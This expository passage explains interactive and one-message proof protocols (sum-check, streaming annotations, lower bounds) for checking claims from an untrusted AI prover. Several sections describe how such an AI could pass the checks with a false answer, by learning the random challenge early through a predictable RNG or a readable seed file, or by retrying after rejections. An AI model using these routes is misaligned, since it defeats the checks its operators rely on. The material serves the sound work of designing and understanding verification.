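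An even smaller number system would remove the logarithm altogether, but shared items could then cancel out. If Alice and Bob calculated modulo 5, a row with five shared items would add up to zero and look just like a row with none. Rubinstein gets round this by having Alice and Bob toss coins to choose a random selection of columns before the AI writes its message. They then ask the AI to add up only those columns. Each column is selected with probability 1/2, and including a column that contains a shared item changes the sum for that item's row. That sum is therefore nonzero at least half of the time, even in a small number system. This brings the total down to O(√n) bits, but the AI's message is now a reply to a question, so the protocol is no longer strictly a one-message proof.

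Rubinstein reports that Chen reached O(√(n log n log log n)) bits for strict one-message proofs in 2018, also with algebraic-geometry codes. Ignoring constants, that is about 9,300 for a million items, compared with 20,000 for √n log n and 1,000 for √n. Rubinstein lists the exact order of growth as an open question.

### Why the cost cannot fall below √n

Klauck's lower bound implies that no better code or polynomial could bring the communication far below √n. The argument turns a one-message proof into a protocol without an AI, then applies known results about such protocols.

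Suppose the AI's message has a bits, the conversation between Alice and Bob has c bits, and they err with probability at most 1/4. To make errors rarer, Alice and Bob first repeat their conversation with fresh coins, keeping the same AI message, and take the majority result. The error probability shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions, so a number proportional to a is enough to bring it below 2⁻²ᵃ. The repeated conversations total on the order of a·c bits.

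Alice and Bob can then do without the AI. A message of a bits has only 2ᵃ possible values, and every disjoint pair of sets has at least one message that convinces them. So at least one message convinces them for a fraction 2⁻ᵃ or more of the disjoint pairs. Alice and Bob agree on such a message in advance and act as if the AI had sent it.

What remains is an ordinary protocol for two parties. It is a poor one, because it may accept only a fraction of about 2⁻ᵃ of the disjoint pairs. But it accepts an overlapping pair with a probability below 2⁻²ᵃ, which is far smaller still. (This is why the repetitions had to come first. With an error of 1/4, Alice and Bob could accept overlapping pairs much more often than disjoint ones.)

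Such a protocol cannot exist if a·c is much smaller than n. By Razborov's result about random sets, only very rare conversations can occur on disjoint pairs without also occurring on overlapping ones. When a·c is much smaller than n, there are too few possible conversations for the very rare ones to have a total probability close to 2⁻ᵃ. Most acceptances must therefore come from more common conversations, which also lead Alice and Bob to accept overlapping pairs at a rate not much below 2⁻ᵃ. This contradicts the limit of 2⁻²ᵃ.

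So a·c must be at least on the order of n, and a and c cannot both be much smaller than √n. The square root arises because the repetitions multiply the length of the conversation by the length of the proof. The same inequality applies to grids of every shape. If the AI sends a tenth as many bits, the lower bound on what Alice and Bob must exchange rises tenfold. The protocol of Abboud and colleagues has the same tradeoff. The product of its two message lengths is on the order of n log² n, which, as Rubinstein notes, is within logarithmic factors of Klauck's bound.

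The proof doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't give a minimum number of bits for a million items. It also assumes that the AI sends one message and that Alice and Bob toss their coins afterwards. If they can then question the AI, the amount of communication needed can fall much further.

### Keeping the random point from the AI

If the AI knows r when it writes its polynomial, it can pass the check with a false one. In the small example with {1, 4} and {2, 4}, suppose the AI knows Bob will pick r = 3, where the true sum is 3. It can send 5x(1 − x), the multiple of x(1 − x) that equals 3 at x = 3, since 5·3·(−2) = −30, which is 3 modulo 11. This polynomial is zero at both rows and gives the right value at r, so Alice accepts it even though she and Bob share item 4. The same method works for any r except a row that contains a shared item.

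The AI doesn't need to know r exactly. With a million items, its polynomial has 1,999 coefficients, and making it zero at all the rows uses up only 1,000 degrees of freedom. The AI can use the other 999 to make the polynomial agree with the true sum at any 999 points outside the grid, so it is certain to pass if it can narrow r down to 999 candidates. It could do that if it could partly predict the random number generator's output or read a configuration file containing the seed.

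Aaronson and Wigderson avoid the problem by having Bob pick r only after the AI has sent its message. After that, r need not be secret, because the AI can no longer change its polynomial. Bob needs a new r for each proof. The AI must also be unable to alter Bob's message to Alice, or it could cheat by replacing one of Bob's values with a number that makes the sum come out right.

The AI's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If it may try again after each rejection, it has about a one-in-a-million chance each time, or roughly 0.1% over a thousand attempts. The operators can limit the number of attempts or have Bob test more points.

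### When Alice and Bob cannot talk to each other

Alice and Bob don't need shared coins for any of this, because Bob can toss his own and send Alice the results in 31 bits. More generally, *Equality, Revisited* (Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck, 2015) cites a 1991 theorem by Newman that a protocol with shared coins for n-bit inputs needs only about log n of them. One party can toss that many and send the results to the other.

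Shared coins become useful when Alice and Bob cannot talk to each other. Suppose the log and the checker are in separate facilities, and they and the AI each send a single report to a referee. The protocol still works if Alice and Bob have agreed on a secret r beforehand. Alice and Bob each send the values of their column polynomials at r, and the referee multiplies the corresponding values, adds up the products and compares the sum with the value of the AI's polynomial at r. With a million items, Alice and Bob each send about 31,000 bits.

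Without a shared secret, Alice doesn't know which r Bob has picked, so she doesn't know which values to send. They can't ask the AI to pass r on, since it must not know r. Bottesch and colleagues solve this by having Alice and Bob each send values for many points, so that at least one point is likely to appear in both reports. They first restrict r to a set of points about ten times as large as the degree of the AI's polynomial. This is just large enough for a random point from the set to expose a lie with a probability of about 90%. Alice and Bob then each pick random points from this set. As in the birthday problem, the number of points they need for a likely match is only on the order of the square root of the set's size.

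The grid now needs more rows than columns, because Alice and Bob must send one value per column for each point they pick. With n^(2/3) rows and n^(1/3) columns, the AI sends on the order of n^(2/3) coefficients. Alice and Bob each pick on the order of n^(1/3) points and send n^(1/3) values for each point. Each of the three messages is then on the order of n^(2/3) log n bits long.

This method saves communication only for sets much larger than a million items. For a million items, the grid has 10,000 rows and 100 columns, and r comes from a set of about 200,000 points. If Alice and Bob each pick 900 of these points, they have one in common about 98% of the time. At 100 values per point and 20 bits per value, each of them sends 1.8 million bits, but sending a whole set would take only a million. Operators who can give the log and the checker a secret random number before the AI writes its message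 would do far better to use that.

Bottesch and colleagues conjecture that n^(2/3) is the right order of growth here, up to the logarithmic factor. Their best lower bound is still √n, which carries over from Klauck's result because Alice and Bob could do the referee's job themselves by talking to each other.

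## A conversation in place of one message

If Alice can reply to the AI's message with random numbers and then receive further messages, the communication needed for disjointness falls from the order of √n to a power of log n. This uses the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992 and Aaronson and Wigderson later adapted to the setting with Alice, Bob and Merlin.

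### One variable at a time

The one-message protocol places the items in a grid, so each item has two coordinates with 1,000 possible values. The sum-check protocol gives each item many coordinates with two possible values. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty bits x₁, …, x₂₀ are enough to number about a million items. Let a(x₁, …, x₂₀) be 1 if Alice has the item with that number and 0 otherwise, and define b in the same way for Bob. The number of shared items is then

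S = Σ a(x₁, …, x₂₀) · b(x₁, …, x₂₀) (over all 2²⁰ settings of the bits)

Alice and Bob again turn their sets into polynomials modulo a prime p. For each item in her set, Alice multiplies 20 factors, one for each bit of the item's number. The factor for bit i is xᵢ if the bit is 1 and 1 − xᵢ if it is 0. The product equals 1 at that item and 0 at every other item. She adds these products to get her polynomial A, and Bob builds B the same way. No variable in A or B has a power above one, so A·B is at most quadratic in each variable. A quadratic has only three coefficients, which keeps the AI's messages short.

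The AI claims that S is 0, and the conversation goes as follows:

1. The AI sends a quadratic g₁(X). It claims that g₁(X) is the sum of A·B over all settings of x₂, …, x₂₀, with X in place of x₁.
2. Alice checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) is 0, the claimed total. She then picks a random number r₁ from 0 to p − 1 and announces it to the AI and Bob.
3. The AI now has to show that the sum with x₁ fixed at r₁ equals g₁(r₁). This sum has half as many terms. The AI sends a quadratic g₂(X) for the second variable, Alice checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁), and she announces a random r₂. They continue in this way through all 20 variables.
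4. Bob sends Alice the single number B(r₁, …, r₂₀). Alice multiplies it by A(r₁, …, r₂₀) and accepts if the result equals g₂₀(r₂₀).

With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, every number takes 61 bits. The AI sends 20 × 3 × 61 = 3,660 bits, Alice sends 20 × 61 = 1,220 bits of challenges, and Bob sends 61 bits. If the AI and Bob are on separate lines, Alice has to send her challenges twice. The AI could leave out one coefficient per round, because Alice can work it out from the equation she is about to check.

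The AI also computes less than in the one-message protocol. After each challenge it can combine the two halves of its table of values for A, using (1 − r₁)·A(0, …) + r₁·A(1, …), and do the same for B. This halves both tables in every round, so the whole proof takes a few million multiplications.

### Following a lie through the rounds

Suppose the sets overlap. Then S is at least 1 and at most 2²⁰, which is less than p, so S is not zero modulo p. The true first quadratic's values at 0 and 1 add up to S, so it would fail Alice's check, and the AI must send a different quadratic to pass. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so unless r₁ is one of those points, g₁(r₁) is not the true value of the smaller sum.

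The AI then starts the second round with a false claim about that smaller sum, and the same argument applies. In each round, the random number has a chance of at most 2/p of turning the AI's false claim into a true one. If this never happens, the last claim is a false statement about a single product, A(r₁, …, r₂₀)·B(r₁, …, r₂₀), which Alice and Bob can check by calculating the product themselves. Over 20 rounds, the AI's chance of success is at most 40/p, or about 2 in 10¹⁷ for the 61-bit prime.

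The four-item example from the one-message protocol, with arithmetic modulo 11, shows how Alice can catch a lie. Items 1 to 4 have the numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11. Alice has {1, 4} and Bob has {2, 4}, so A = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + x₁x₂ and B = x₂. The true first polynomial is X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, the number of shared items. Suppose the AI claims that there are no shared items and sends the zero polynomial, which passes the first check. Alice picks r₁ = 3, so the values of the AI's next polynomial at 0 and 1 must add up to 0. The true second polynomial is 5X² − 2X, whose values add up to 3, so the AI sends 5X² − 5X instead. Alice picks r₂ = 4. The AI's polynomial gives 60, which is 5 modulo 11, but A(3, 4)·B(3, 4) is 7·4 = 28, which is 6 modulo 11. Alice rejects because the two values differ.

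If the AI had known that r₁ would be 3, it could have sent 5X(1 − X), the same false polynomial that defeats the one-message check. Its claim about the remaining sum would then have been true, so it could have answered every later question honestly, and Alice would have accepted.

The AI can get a false claim accepted if it learns the challenge for any one of the 20 rounds before sending that round's quadratic. A quadratic has three coefficients, and the AI needs only two of them to pass Alice's check and match the true value at the known challenge. It can usually use the third to match the true value at a second possible challenge. Alice must therefore draw each challenge, or at least reveal it, only after the AI has sent the quadratic it will test. Sending all 20 challenges at the start to save time would make the protocol worthless.

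### How many rounds are worth having

Twenty rounds can be slow if each takes a trip across a network. Alice, Bob and the AI can use fewer rounds by giving each coordinate more values. With 100 values per coordinate, three coordinates cover a million items. The AI sends a polynomial for the first coordinate, receives a challenge, and sends a polynomial for the second. Bob then sends 100 numbers, one for each value of the third coordinate, and Alice adds up the last products herself. With k messages from the AI, all the messages together take on the order of n^(1/(k+1)) log n bits. Aaronson and Wigderson give n^(1/3), n^(1/4) and n^(1/5) for two, three and four messages.

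The table below applies this to about a million items and the 31-bit prime from the one-message protocol. The chance of error is below one in a million in every row.

| Messages from the AI | Values per coordinate | Bits from the AI | Challenges and Bob's values | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 62,000 | 31,000 | 93,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 12,300 | 3,200 | 15,500 |
| 3 | 32 | 5,900 | 1,100 | 6,900 |
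| 5 | 10 | 2,900 | 500 | 3,400 |
| 9 | 4 | 2,000 | 400 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,900 | 700 | 2,500 |

Most of the saving comes from the second and third messages. Beyond nine, the additional challenges take more bits than the shorter polynomials save.

For large n, the 20-round version generalises to log n rounds of three numbers each. Each number takes about log n bits because p must exceed n, so the total is on the order of log² n bits. Aaronson and Wigderson's best stated bound is O(log n log log n). One way to reach it is for Alice to pick a much smaller prime at random at the start. A small prime might divide the number of shared items and make an overlap look like zero, but a number up to n has few prime factors, so a random prime is unlikely to be one of them.

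For a million items, Alice could choose among the 118 primes between 256 and 1,024, at most two of which can divide S. The AI then sends only 600 bits, but the chance of error rises to about 17%, and it takes eight repetitions to bring it below one in a million. The 31-bit prime reaches that error rate with less communication, so the improvement is mainly theoretical for sets of this size.

The protocol for disjointness extends to every property that a computation with little memory can decide, and *Fine-grained Complexity Meets IP = PSPACE* (2018) relies on this extension.

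### A checker that reads the output once

The same polynomials help a checker that sees all of a long output but cannot store it. Suppose an AI prints a list of a million record numbers, and the checker wants to know whether any record appears twice. If aᵢ is the number of times record i appears, the sum of the squares aᵢ² equals the length of the list exactly when there are no repeats. A checker without help needs memory proportional to the number of possible records to compute such a sum exactly.

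*Annotations in Data Streams* (Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues, 2013) studies a checker that reads data while an untrusted helper adds notes to it. The checker cannot reply to the helper. The paper measures the length of the notes and how much memory the checker needs.

A version of the one-message protocol works here. Before the list begins, the checker picks a secret random number r. It arranges the possible records in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and keeps a running total for each column. By the end of the list, each total equals that column's polynomial evaluated at r. The AI then sends one polynomial, the sum of the squares of the column polynomials. The checker checks that this polynomial's value at r equals the sum of the squares of its 1,000 totals, then adds up the polynomial's values at the 1,000 rows to get the answer. With 31-bit numbers, the checker stores about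 31,000 bits and the AI's message is about 62,000 bits long.

A checker with less memory needs longer notes. For many problems, if the checker cannot reply, its memory multiplied by the length of the notes must be at least on the order of n. This holds even for looking up one entry when the checker learns only afterwards which entry it wants. At the extremes, the checker either stores everything or keeps only a fingerprint while the AI sends the whole output again. *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Annotated Graph Streams* (Thaler, 2014) found that notes don't help at all with some problems, such as deciding whether a network is connected when its links are streamed in one particular way.

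Letting the checker reply removes this barrier. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) combines an earlier version of the annotation model with the sum-check protocol. The checker picks all of its challenges r₁, …, r₂₀ before the list begins and keeps them secret. For each record, it computes that record's product of 20 factors at the secret point and adds it to a running total, which equals A(r₁, …, r₂₀) when the list ends. The AI and the checker then run the sum-check protocol on A², and the checker reveals its challenges one by one. Between the list and the conversation, the checker has to store 21 numbers, which take about 160 bytes with the 61-bit prime.

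To compare two lists, the checker keeps a second running total for B and runs the protocol on A·B. It then plays both Alice and Bob, and can test whether the lists are disjoint without storing either.

### What the experiments measured

Cormode and colleagues programmed both parties in C++ and compared the many-round protocol for sums of squares with the one-message version. They ran both protocols on one core of a machine with 32 GB of memory. The data were artificial, and each item occurred a random number of times between 0 and 1,000. Using artificial data matters little for soundness, which depends only on the checker's random choices.

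The checker did a similar amount of work in the two protocols. It processed about 21 million items per second with many rounds and 35 million with one message, and it checked the proof in less than a millisecond. For about four million possible items, however, the prover took minutes to generate the one-message proof and 0.2 seconds to generate the many-round proof. Doubling the size of the input multiplied the prover's time by 2.8 with one message and by 2 with many rounds.

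The many-round protocol also kept the checker's memory and the proof below one kilobyte each, even for gigabytes of data, while the one-message protocol needed up to a megabyte for a billion possible items. Cormode and colleagues extrapolated that a single processor could prove such a sum for a terabyte of internet addresses in about 200 minutes, roughly as long as it takes to read that much data from a disk.

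They also altered parts of the proofs, or computed them for slightly different data, and the checker rejected every one. These tests show that the program works, but no experiment could confirm an error probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, so for that users have to rely on the mathematical proof and the secrecy of the random numbers.

The challenges stay secret for only one conversation. Once the AI receives them, it can construct false proofs that match the correct values at those points, so the checker cannot reuse them for a second question about the same output. It cannot draw new ones either, because the output has already streamed past. Cormode and colleagues suggest asking several questions in parallel, with the same challenges revealed round by round, or keeping independent copies of the secret numbers from the start. At 160 bytes each, a hundred copies take 16 kilobytes. If it keeps copies,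 the checker has to decide beforehand how many times it may want to question the AI.

### Two messages for a lookup

Looking up an entry takes much less conversation. Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues showed in *Verifiable Stream Computation and Arthur-Merlin Communication* (2015) that one question and one answer are enough. Suppose the output is a string of 2²⁰ bits, and the checker later wants to know the bit at position j. While reading the string, the checker computed A(r) at a secret random point r with 20 coordinates, as before. Position j is also a point with 20 coordinates, each 0 or 1.

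The checker sends the AI the line through j and r, without revealing where r lies on it. Along this line, A becomes a one-variable polynomial of degree at most 20, and the AI replies with its 21 coefficients. The checker compares the polynomial's value at r with the number it has stored. If they match, it reads off the value at j, which is the bit it needs.

An AI that lies about the bit has to send a false polynomial, which agrees with the true one at no more than 20 points of the line. To the AI, r is equally likely to be any point on the line other than j, so the chance that the lie goes undetected is at most 20/(p − 1). With the 61-bit prime, the question takes 2,440 bits and the answer about 1,280.

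Klauck and Prakash had claimed that even a lookup needs on the order of n^(1/(k+1)) bits when the prover sends k messages and the checker replies between them. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that this proof assumes the checker's messages don't depend on the input. That is true of the sum-check protocol, where the messages are random numbers, but the line the checker sends in the lookup depends on j. Goldwasser and Sipser proved that public coins can replace private ones, but the lookup result shows that private coins can be exponentially better for a checker that reads its input once, when the number of messages is fixed.

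Three messages are enough to find the median of a stream of numbers, or the closest match to a given item in a large collection. They help less with disjointness. If the checker reads one list and then the other, and its questions depend only on the second list, three messages still require at least on the order of n^(1/3) bits. The protocol with two messages from the AI matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. It is not known whether questions that depend on both lists could reduce the number of bits.

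### Coins before the message

In the sum-check protocol, the AI must not see a coin toss before it sends the polynomial that the toss will test. In other protocols, it helps if the AI sees the coin tosses before it sends its message. Suppose Alice and Bob's items are in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The AI claims that every row contains an item they share, and Alice and Bob know that if this claim is false, at least half of the rows contain no shared item.

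Alice and Bob can toss coins to pick a row and ask the AI to name a shared item in it, which takes 10 bits. If the claim is false, the AI will fail at least half the time, so asking about 20 random rows reduces its chance of success to about one in a million. Its answers take 200 bits in all. Knowing the rows before it answers doesn't help it cheat, because Alice and Bob can check for certain whether they both have the item it names. If the AI had to write before the coin tosses, it would not know which rows to prepare for, and naming an item in every row would take 10,000 bits.

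Klauck proved that the gap can be exponential. For one problem where, as here, the inputs are known to be one of two kinds, O(log n) bits are enough if the coins are tossed before the AI writes, but the communication is at least on the order of n^(1/6) bits if the AI writes first.

The gap in the other direction is much smaller, because putting the coins first never requires more than about the square of the communication that a one-message proof requires. Alice and Bob can repeat their test until errors are so rare that, for most outcomes of the coins, no false message passes, so the AI can see the coins before it writes. For disjointness, however, the square of √n is n, which is no better than having no AI. Aaronson and Wigderson left open whether a single random challenge followed by a single reply could bring the communication for disjointness below √n.

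## Limits on how short a proof can be

Alice and Bob can settle disjointness for a million items in about 2,400 bits by conversing with an untrusted AI. But nearly all comparisons of two long strings require a lot of communication, with or without a prover, and this has been proven unconditionally. For many specific comparisons, the true limit may be far higher than researchers currently know how to prove. When the verifier can read the whole input and is limited only by time, as when checking a claim that a logical formula has a solution, the known limits hold only if certain widely believed conjectures are true.

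### Counting functions and protocols

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold n bits and want to answer a yes-or-no question about both strings. A function assigns an answer to each of the 4ⁿ pairs of strings, so there are 2^(4ⁿ) functions. There are far fewer protocols that use few bits than there are functions. With two bits each, there are 16 pairs and 65,536 functions. If Alice and Bob exchange a single bit and toss no coins, they can compute only 30 of these functions. Sixteen depend only on Alice's string and 16 depend only on Bob's, with the two constant functions counted in both groups.

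The same comparison works for one-message proofs. Suppose the AI sends *a* bits and Alice and Bob exchange *c* bits, with *a* + *c* at most *n* and an error of at most 1/3.

1. Fix the AI's message and the outcome of the coins. Alice and Bob then follow a definite plan. At each point of the conversation, the plan specifies who sends the next bit and which bit that person sends for each of their 2ⁿ possible strings. This allows 2·2^(2ⁿ) choices at each point, and a conversation of c bits has fewer than 2ᶜ such points. Each of the 2ᶜ possible endings also means either "accept" or "reject". In total there are at most 2^((2ⁿ + 2)·2ᶜ) plans.
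2. Replace the coins with a fixed list of 38n outcomes, from which Alice and Bob pick one at random. If someone draws this list at random, the chance that at least half of it gives the wrong verdict for a particular pair of strings and a particular message is at most e^(−38n/18), by a standard inequality. There are at most 2³ⁿ combinations of strings and message, and 2³ⁿ·e^(−38n/18) is less than 1. Some list therefore works for all of them at once. (Newman's theorem about shared coins has the same proof.)
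3. The function is now fully determined by one plan for each message and each outcome on the list. Its value is "yes" exactly when some message leads more than half of the plans to accept. One-message proofs of this length can therefore handle at most 2^((2ⁿ + 2)·2^(a+c)·38n) functions.

Handling all 2^(4ⁿ) functions requires a + c to be at least about n − log(38n). For strings of a million bits, log(38n) is about 25. If a + c is at most n − 26, the proofs work for fewer than one function in 2^(0.4·4ⁿ), counting every way of dividing the bits between the message and the conversation. So almost every function needs at least 999,975 bits. Without an AI, Alice can send her whole string in a protocol that takes 1,000,001 bits, so for almost every function, an AI that sees both strings saves at most 26 bits.

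The count is the same if Alice and Bob toss their coins before the AI writes its message. Only the last step changes, where the answer is "yes" if, for more than half of the coin outcomes, some message leads to acceptance.

This rules out a universal method for shortening proofs, but it says nothing about any particular function. Almost all functions have no program shorter than about 4ⁿ bits, and for n = 1,000,000 that number has more than 600,000 digits. No AI could store such a function, let alone make claims about it. The properties people want to check usually have short descriptions, which makes them rare exceptions, and they may also be exceptions in how much communication they need, as disjointness is. (A check that depends on an oracle, such as human judgement, may have no short description.)

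### Specific functions and the square root of n

According to *The layer complexity of Arthur-Merlin-like communication*, nobody in 2018 could name an explicit function that needs much more than √n bits in a one-message proof. An explicit function is one that can reasonably be computed from its definition. "The first function in alphabetical order that needs 999,975 bits" is well defined but not explicit, because finding it would mean checking an enormous number of functions and protocols.

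Disjointness is not a candidate, because its one-message proof takes only about √n log n bits. The inner product function, which asks whether the number of shared items is odd, is not a candidate either, because Aaronson and Wigderson's grid protocol gives Alice that number. Klauck's lower bound of order √n is therefore nearly tight for both functions.

Gavinsky explains why it is hard to prove a higher bound for another function. In a one-message proof, each possible message comes with a test that Alice and Bob run on their strings, and the claim is true exactly when some message passes its test. He defines a more permissive model, in which the list of tests may depend on the input distribution and the error ε that Alice and Bob tolerate. A proof of complexity k consists of a k-bit message and a conversation of about k·log(1/ε) bits, as many as repeating a test would take. Every known lower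 bound for one-message proofs also holds in this model.

Suppose a function has an A-bit coins-first proof, in which Alice and Bob toss coins before the AI writes. Gavinsky shows that the function's complexity in the permissive model is then at most on the order of √(n·A). For example, ignoring constants, let n be one million and A be 100. Repeating the coins-first proof 100 times takes 10,000 bits and reduces the error to about 2^(−100). Alice and Bob know the distribution of the inputs in the permissive model, so they can choose the best coin outcome in advance, which leaves a list of messages with simple tests.

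If they tolerate an error above 2^(−100), they use this list. If they want a smaller error, the model allows them a conversation of 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 bits, so Alice can send her whole string. A factor of 10,000 is enough in both cases.

Anyone who proves that a function needs L bits in the permissive model therefore also proves that its coins-first proofs need on the order of L²/n bits. If L is much larger than √n, this is a new result about coins-first proofs. Nobody had proved that those need more than order log n bits for an explicit function. The other way to prove a bound much larger than √n for one-message proofs is to use an argument that fails in the permissive model, because it relies on a real one-message proof having a single list of tests for all distributions and errors. Gavinsky knew of no such argument, and he lists even a bound of order √(n log n) as an open question.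 When n is a million, that bound would be about 4,500 bits, instead of the 1,000 given by √n.

### When the coins come first

The bound of order log n for coins-first proofs comes from the lookup problem, in which Alice has a string and Bob has a position in it. Lookup is a special case of disjointness, where Bob's set contains a single item. For disjointness on a million items, the proven results were therefore consistent with anything from about 20 bits to a million, up to constant factors. In 2003, Klauck thought an efficient coins-first proof for disjointness was unlikely but could not rule it out.

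Most methods for proving lower bounds examine one conversation at a time. The input pairs that lead to a given conversation form a rectangle. If a rectangle contains two pairs, it also contains the mixed pairs made by swapping their second inputs, as in the arguments for equality and disjointness. Razborov's proof, for example, limits the size of rectangles that contain few overlapping pairs. Without an AI, and with the coins fixed, each input pair leads to only one conversation, so the total error is the sum of the errors in the rectangles.

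In a coins-first proof the rectangles can overlap, because several messages may work for the same input pair. For example, a proof might have 1,000 possible messages. Alice and Bob accept each message on a different thousandth of the pairs where the claim is true, and they accept all of the messages on the same thousandth of the pairs where it is false. If true and false claims are equally common, the claim is false for half of the pairs on which they accept any given message. But the protocol as a whole accepts only one false claim in a thousand, because the errors all fall on the same pairs.

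Klauck found a problem in 2011 where something like this occurs. It has a coins-first proof of O(log n) bits, although for some distribution of inputs every rectangle is either exponentially small or wrong almost half the time. An argument based only on the size and error of individual rectangles therefore can't establish a lower bound for coins-first proofs. Such an argument can work for one-message proofs, because Alice and Bob can make errors rare enough by repeating their test on the same message.

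Gavinsky extended the existing methods to a restricted kind of coins-first proof, in which errors must become rarer as more messages can prove the same true claim. He showed that the inner product function has no efficient proof of this kind. It was unknown how much communication disjointness needs, even when a true claim has only one valid message for each outcome of the coins.

### A claim that a formula is satisfiable

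Alice and Bob need to communicate because neither knows the other's string. In many checks, however, the verifier has the whole input and lacks only the time to work out the answer. For example, an AI might claim that some input makes a certain program crash. Engineers can translate such a claim into a logical formula like (x or y) and (not x or z), but with many more true-or-false variables. The formula is satisfiable if some setting of the variables makes it true. The AI can prove that the formula is satisfiable by sending such a setting, which takes a million bits for a million variables.

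Whether a cleverer proof could be much shorter matters beyond formulas, because satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that every claim in the class NP can be translated into a claim that some formula is satisfiable. NP contains the claims whose proofs are reasonably short and can be checked in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length.

Nobody can currently prove an unconditional limit for satisfiability. If satisfiability had a fast algorithm, the verifier could run it and would need no bits from the AI. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but whether one does is the unsolved P versus NP problem. The known results therefore show only that very short proofs for satisfiability would have implausible consequences.

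Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proofs with Bounded Communication*, showed that a verifier can simulate a short conversation without a prover. If the prover and the verifier exchange at most c bits in total, the possible conversations form a tree with at most 2^(c+1) partial conversations. The verifier can work backwards from the ends of the tree. Where the prover speaks next, the verifier takes the reply with the best chance of acceptance, and where the verifier speaks next, it takes the average over its own coin tosses. At the start of the tree, this gives the highest acceptance probability that any prover can achieve, which is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false. The verifier therefore learns whether the claim is true.

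The coins may have too many outcomes to average over, so the verifier takes a random sample of them. The sample has to give a good estimate for every prover at once. A prover's strategy is a table with a reply to each partial conversation, so there are at most 2^(c·2ᶜ) strategies for a conversation of c bits. With m outcomes in the sample, the estimate of a particular strategy's chance of success is off by more than 0.1 with probability at most 2·e^(−0.02m). A sample of about 35·c·2ᶜ outcomes is therefore large enough. For a conversation of 20 bits, that is about 730 million outcomes, which a computer can handle if each one is quick to check. For 100 bits, it is about 4 × 10³³, which is too many for any computer to check.

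The simulation takes 2^(O(c)) steps times a polynomial in the input length. If satisfiability had a proof with a total of O(log n) bits, a randomised algorithm could therefore decide it in polynomial time. A proof of about √v bits for formulas with v variables would give a 2^(O(√v))-step algorithm. This would be far faster than any known method and would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

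Sampling also extends the counting argument to Alice, Bob and an AI who exchange many messages. The list of coin outcomes must now work for every strategy of the AI, so it must be much longer, on the order of L·2ᴸ outcomes when the parties exchange L bits in total. The rest of the count is the same and shows that almost all functions need at least about n/2 bits, however many rounds the parties use. For strings of a million bits, that is about half a million bits, including the challenges.

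### When only the prover's bits count

An operator may care mainly about how many bits the untrusted prover sends. Goldreich and Håstad obtain nearly the same result when they count only those bits, provided the verifier shows the prover all its coin tosses. The verifier may then have a huge number of possible questions at each step, but the simulation can estimate the average from a modest random sample of them. If the prover sends c bits, the simulation takes 2^(O(c log c)) steps times a polynomial.

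A verifier that keeps its random choices secret can test some claims using one-bit answers from the AI. Suppose the AI claims that two networks have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. No known polynomial-time algorithm can decide this without help. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the AI and asks which network it came from. If the structures differ, the AI can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled network could equally have come from either, so the AI is right only half the time. Twenty rounds take 20 bits from the AI and reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a million.

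For such protocols, Goldreich and Håstad's simulation has to sample the verifier's next question by finding coin tosses that fit the conversation so far, which can be as hard as satisfiability. They use an NP oracle to find these coin tosses. That oracle could decide whether the formula is satisfiable with a single query, so the result does not limit how short proofs of satisfiability can be. They left finding evidence that such proofs cannot be short as an open problem.

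This evidence comes from *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002), where a laconic prover is one that sends few bits. The paper's simplest argument covers proofs in which an honest prover always convinces the verifier. The proof becomes a game in which an opponent replaces the verifier and chooses questions freely instead of at random. The opponent wins if it can then show coin tosses that would have made the real verifier ask the same questions and reject.

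If the claim is true, the honest prover always wins this game, because no coin tosses lead to a rejection. If the claim is false, no prover can be sure of winning. In a finite game without hidden moves or ties, one player must have a winning strategy, so the opponent has one when the claim is false. That strategy is a table that gives the next question for every sequence of replies so far. If the prover sends b bits, the table has fewer than 2^(b+1) entries, or about two million for 20 bits. Anyone can check the table by trying all the replies.

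The table is a proof that the original claim is false. If satisfiability had a proof of this kind with O(log n) bits from the prover, every unsatisfiable formula would have a certificate of polynomial length that a computer could check quickly without randomness, and so NP would equal coNP. Most researchers doubt this, because there is no obvious short way to show that all 2ᵛ settings fail.

If an honest prover may sometimes fail, the opponent can win even when the claim is true, so Goldreich and colleagues count the coin outcomes that lead to rejection. Against the best prover, these make up at least 2/3 of all outcomes if the claim is false and at most 1/3 if it is true. A second prover, trying to show that the claim is false, can convince a verifier that the count is large by following the original conversation step by step. Wherever the original prover would speak, the second prover must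 account for every reply the original prover could give. This multiplies the work by at most 2ᵇ, which is feasible only because b is small.

Each time the original verifier would send a question, the second prover groups the possible questions by how many rejecting outcomes they lead to, and the verifier checks a random sample from these groups. The counts within each group have to be close. Goldwasser and Sipser's earlier method allowed them to differ by a factor of two, which could lose a lot of accuracy at each step. They made up for this by repeating the original proof many times beforehand, but here that would increase b.

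If satisfiability had an interactive proof in which the prover sent only O(log n) bits over a constant number of messages, then unsatisfiability would have an interactive proof with a constant number of messages. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, by a theorem of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes of increasingly hard problems, and most researchers believe that each level contains problems the level below does not. If the prover instead sent a fixed power of log n bits, unsatisfiability would have proofs with a constant number of messages and quasi-polynomial length, about 2 to the power of a polynomial in log n. This consequence is weaker but still implausible.

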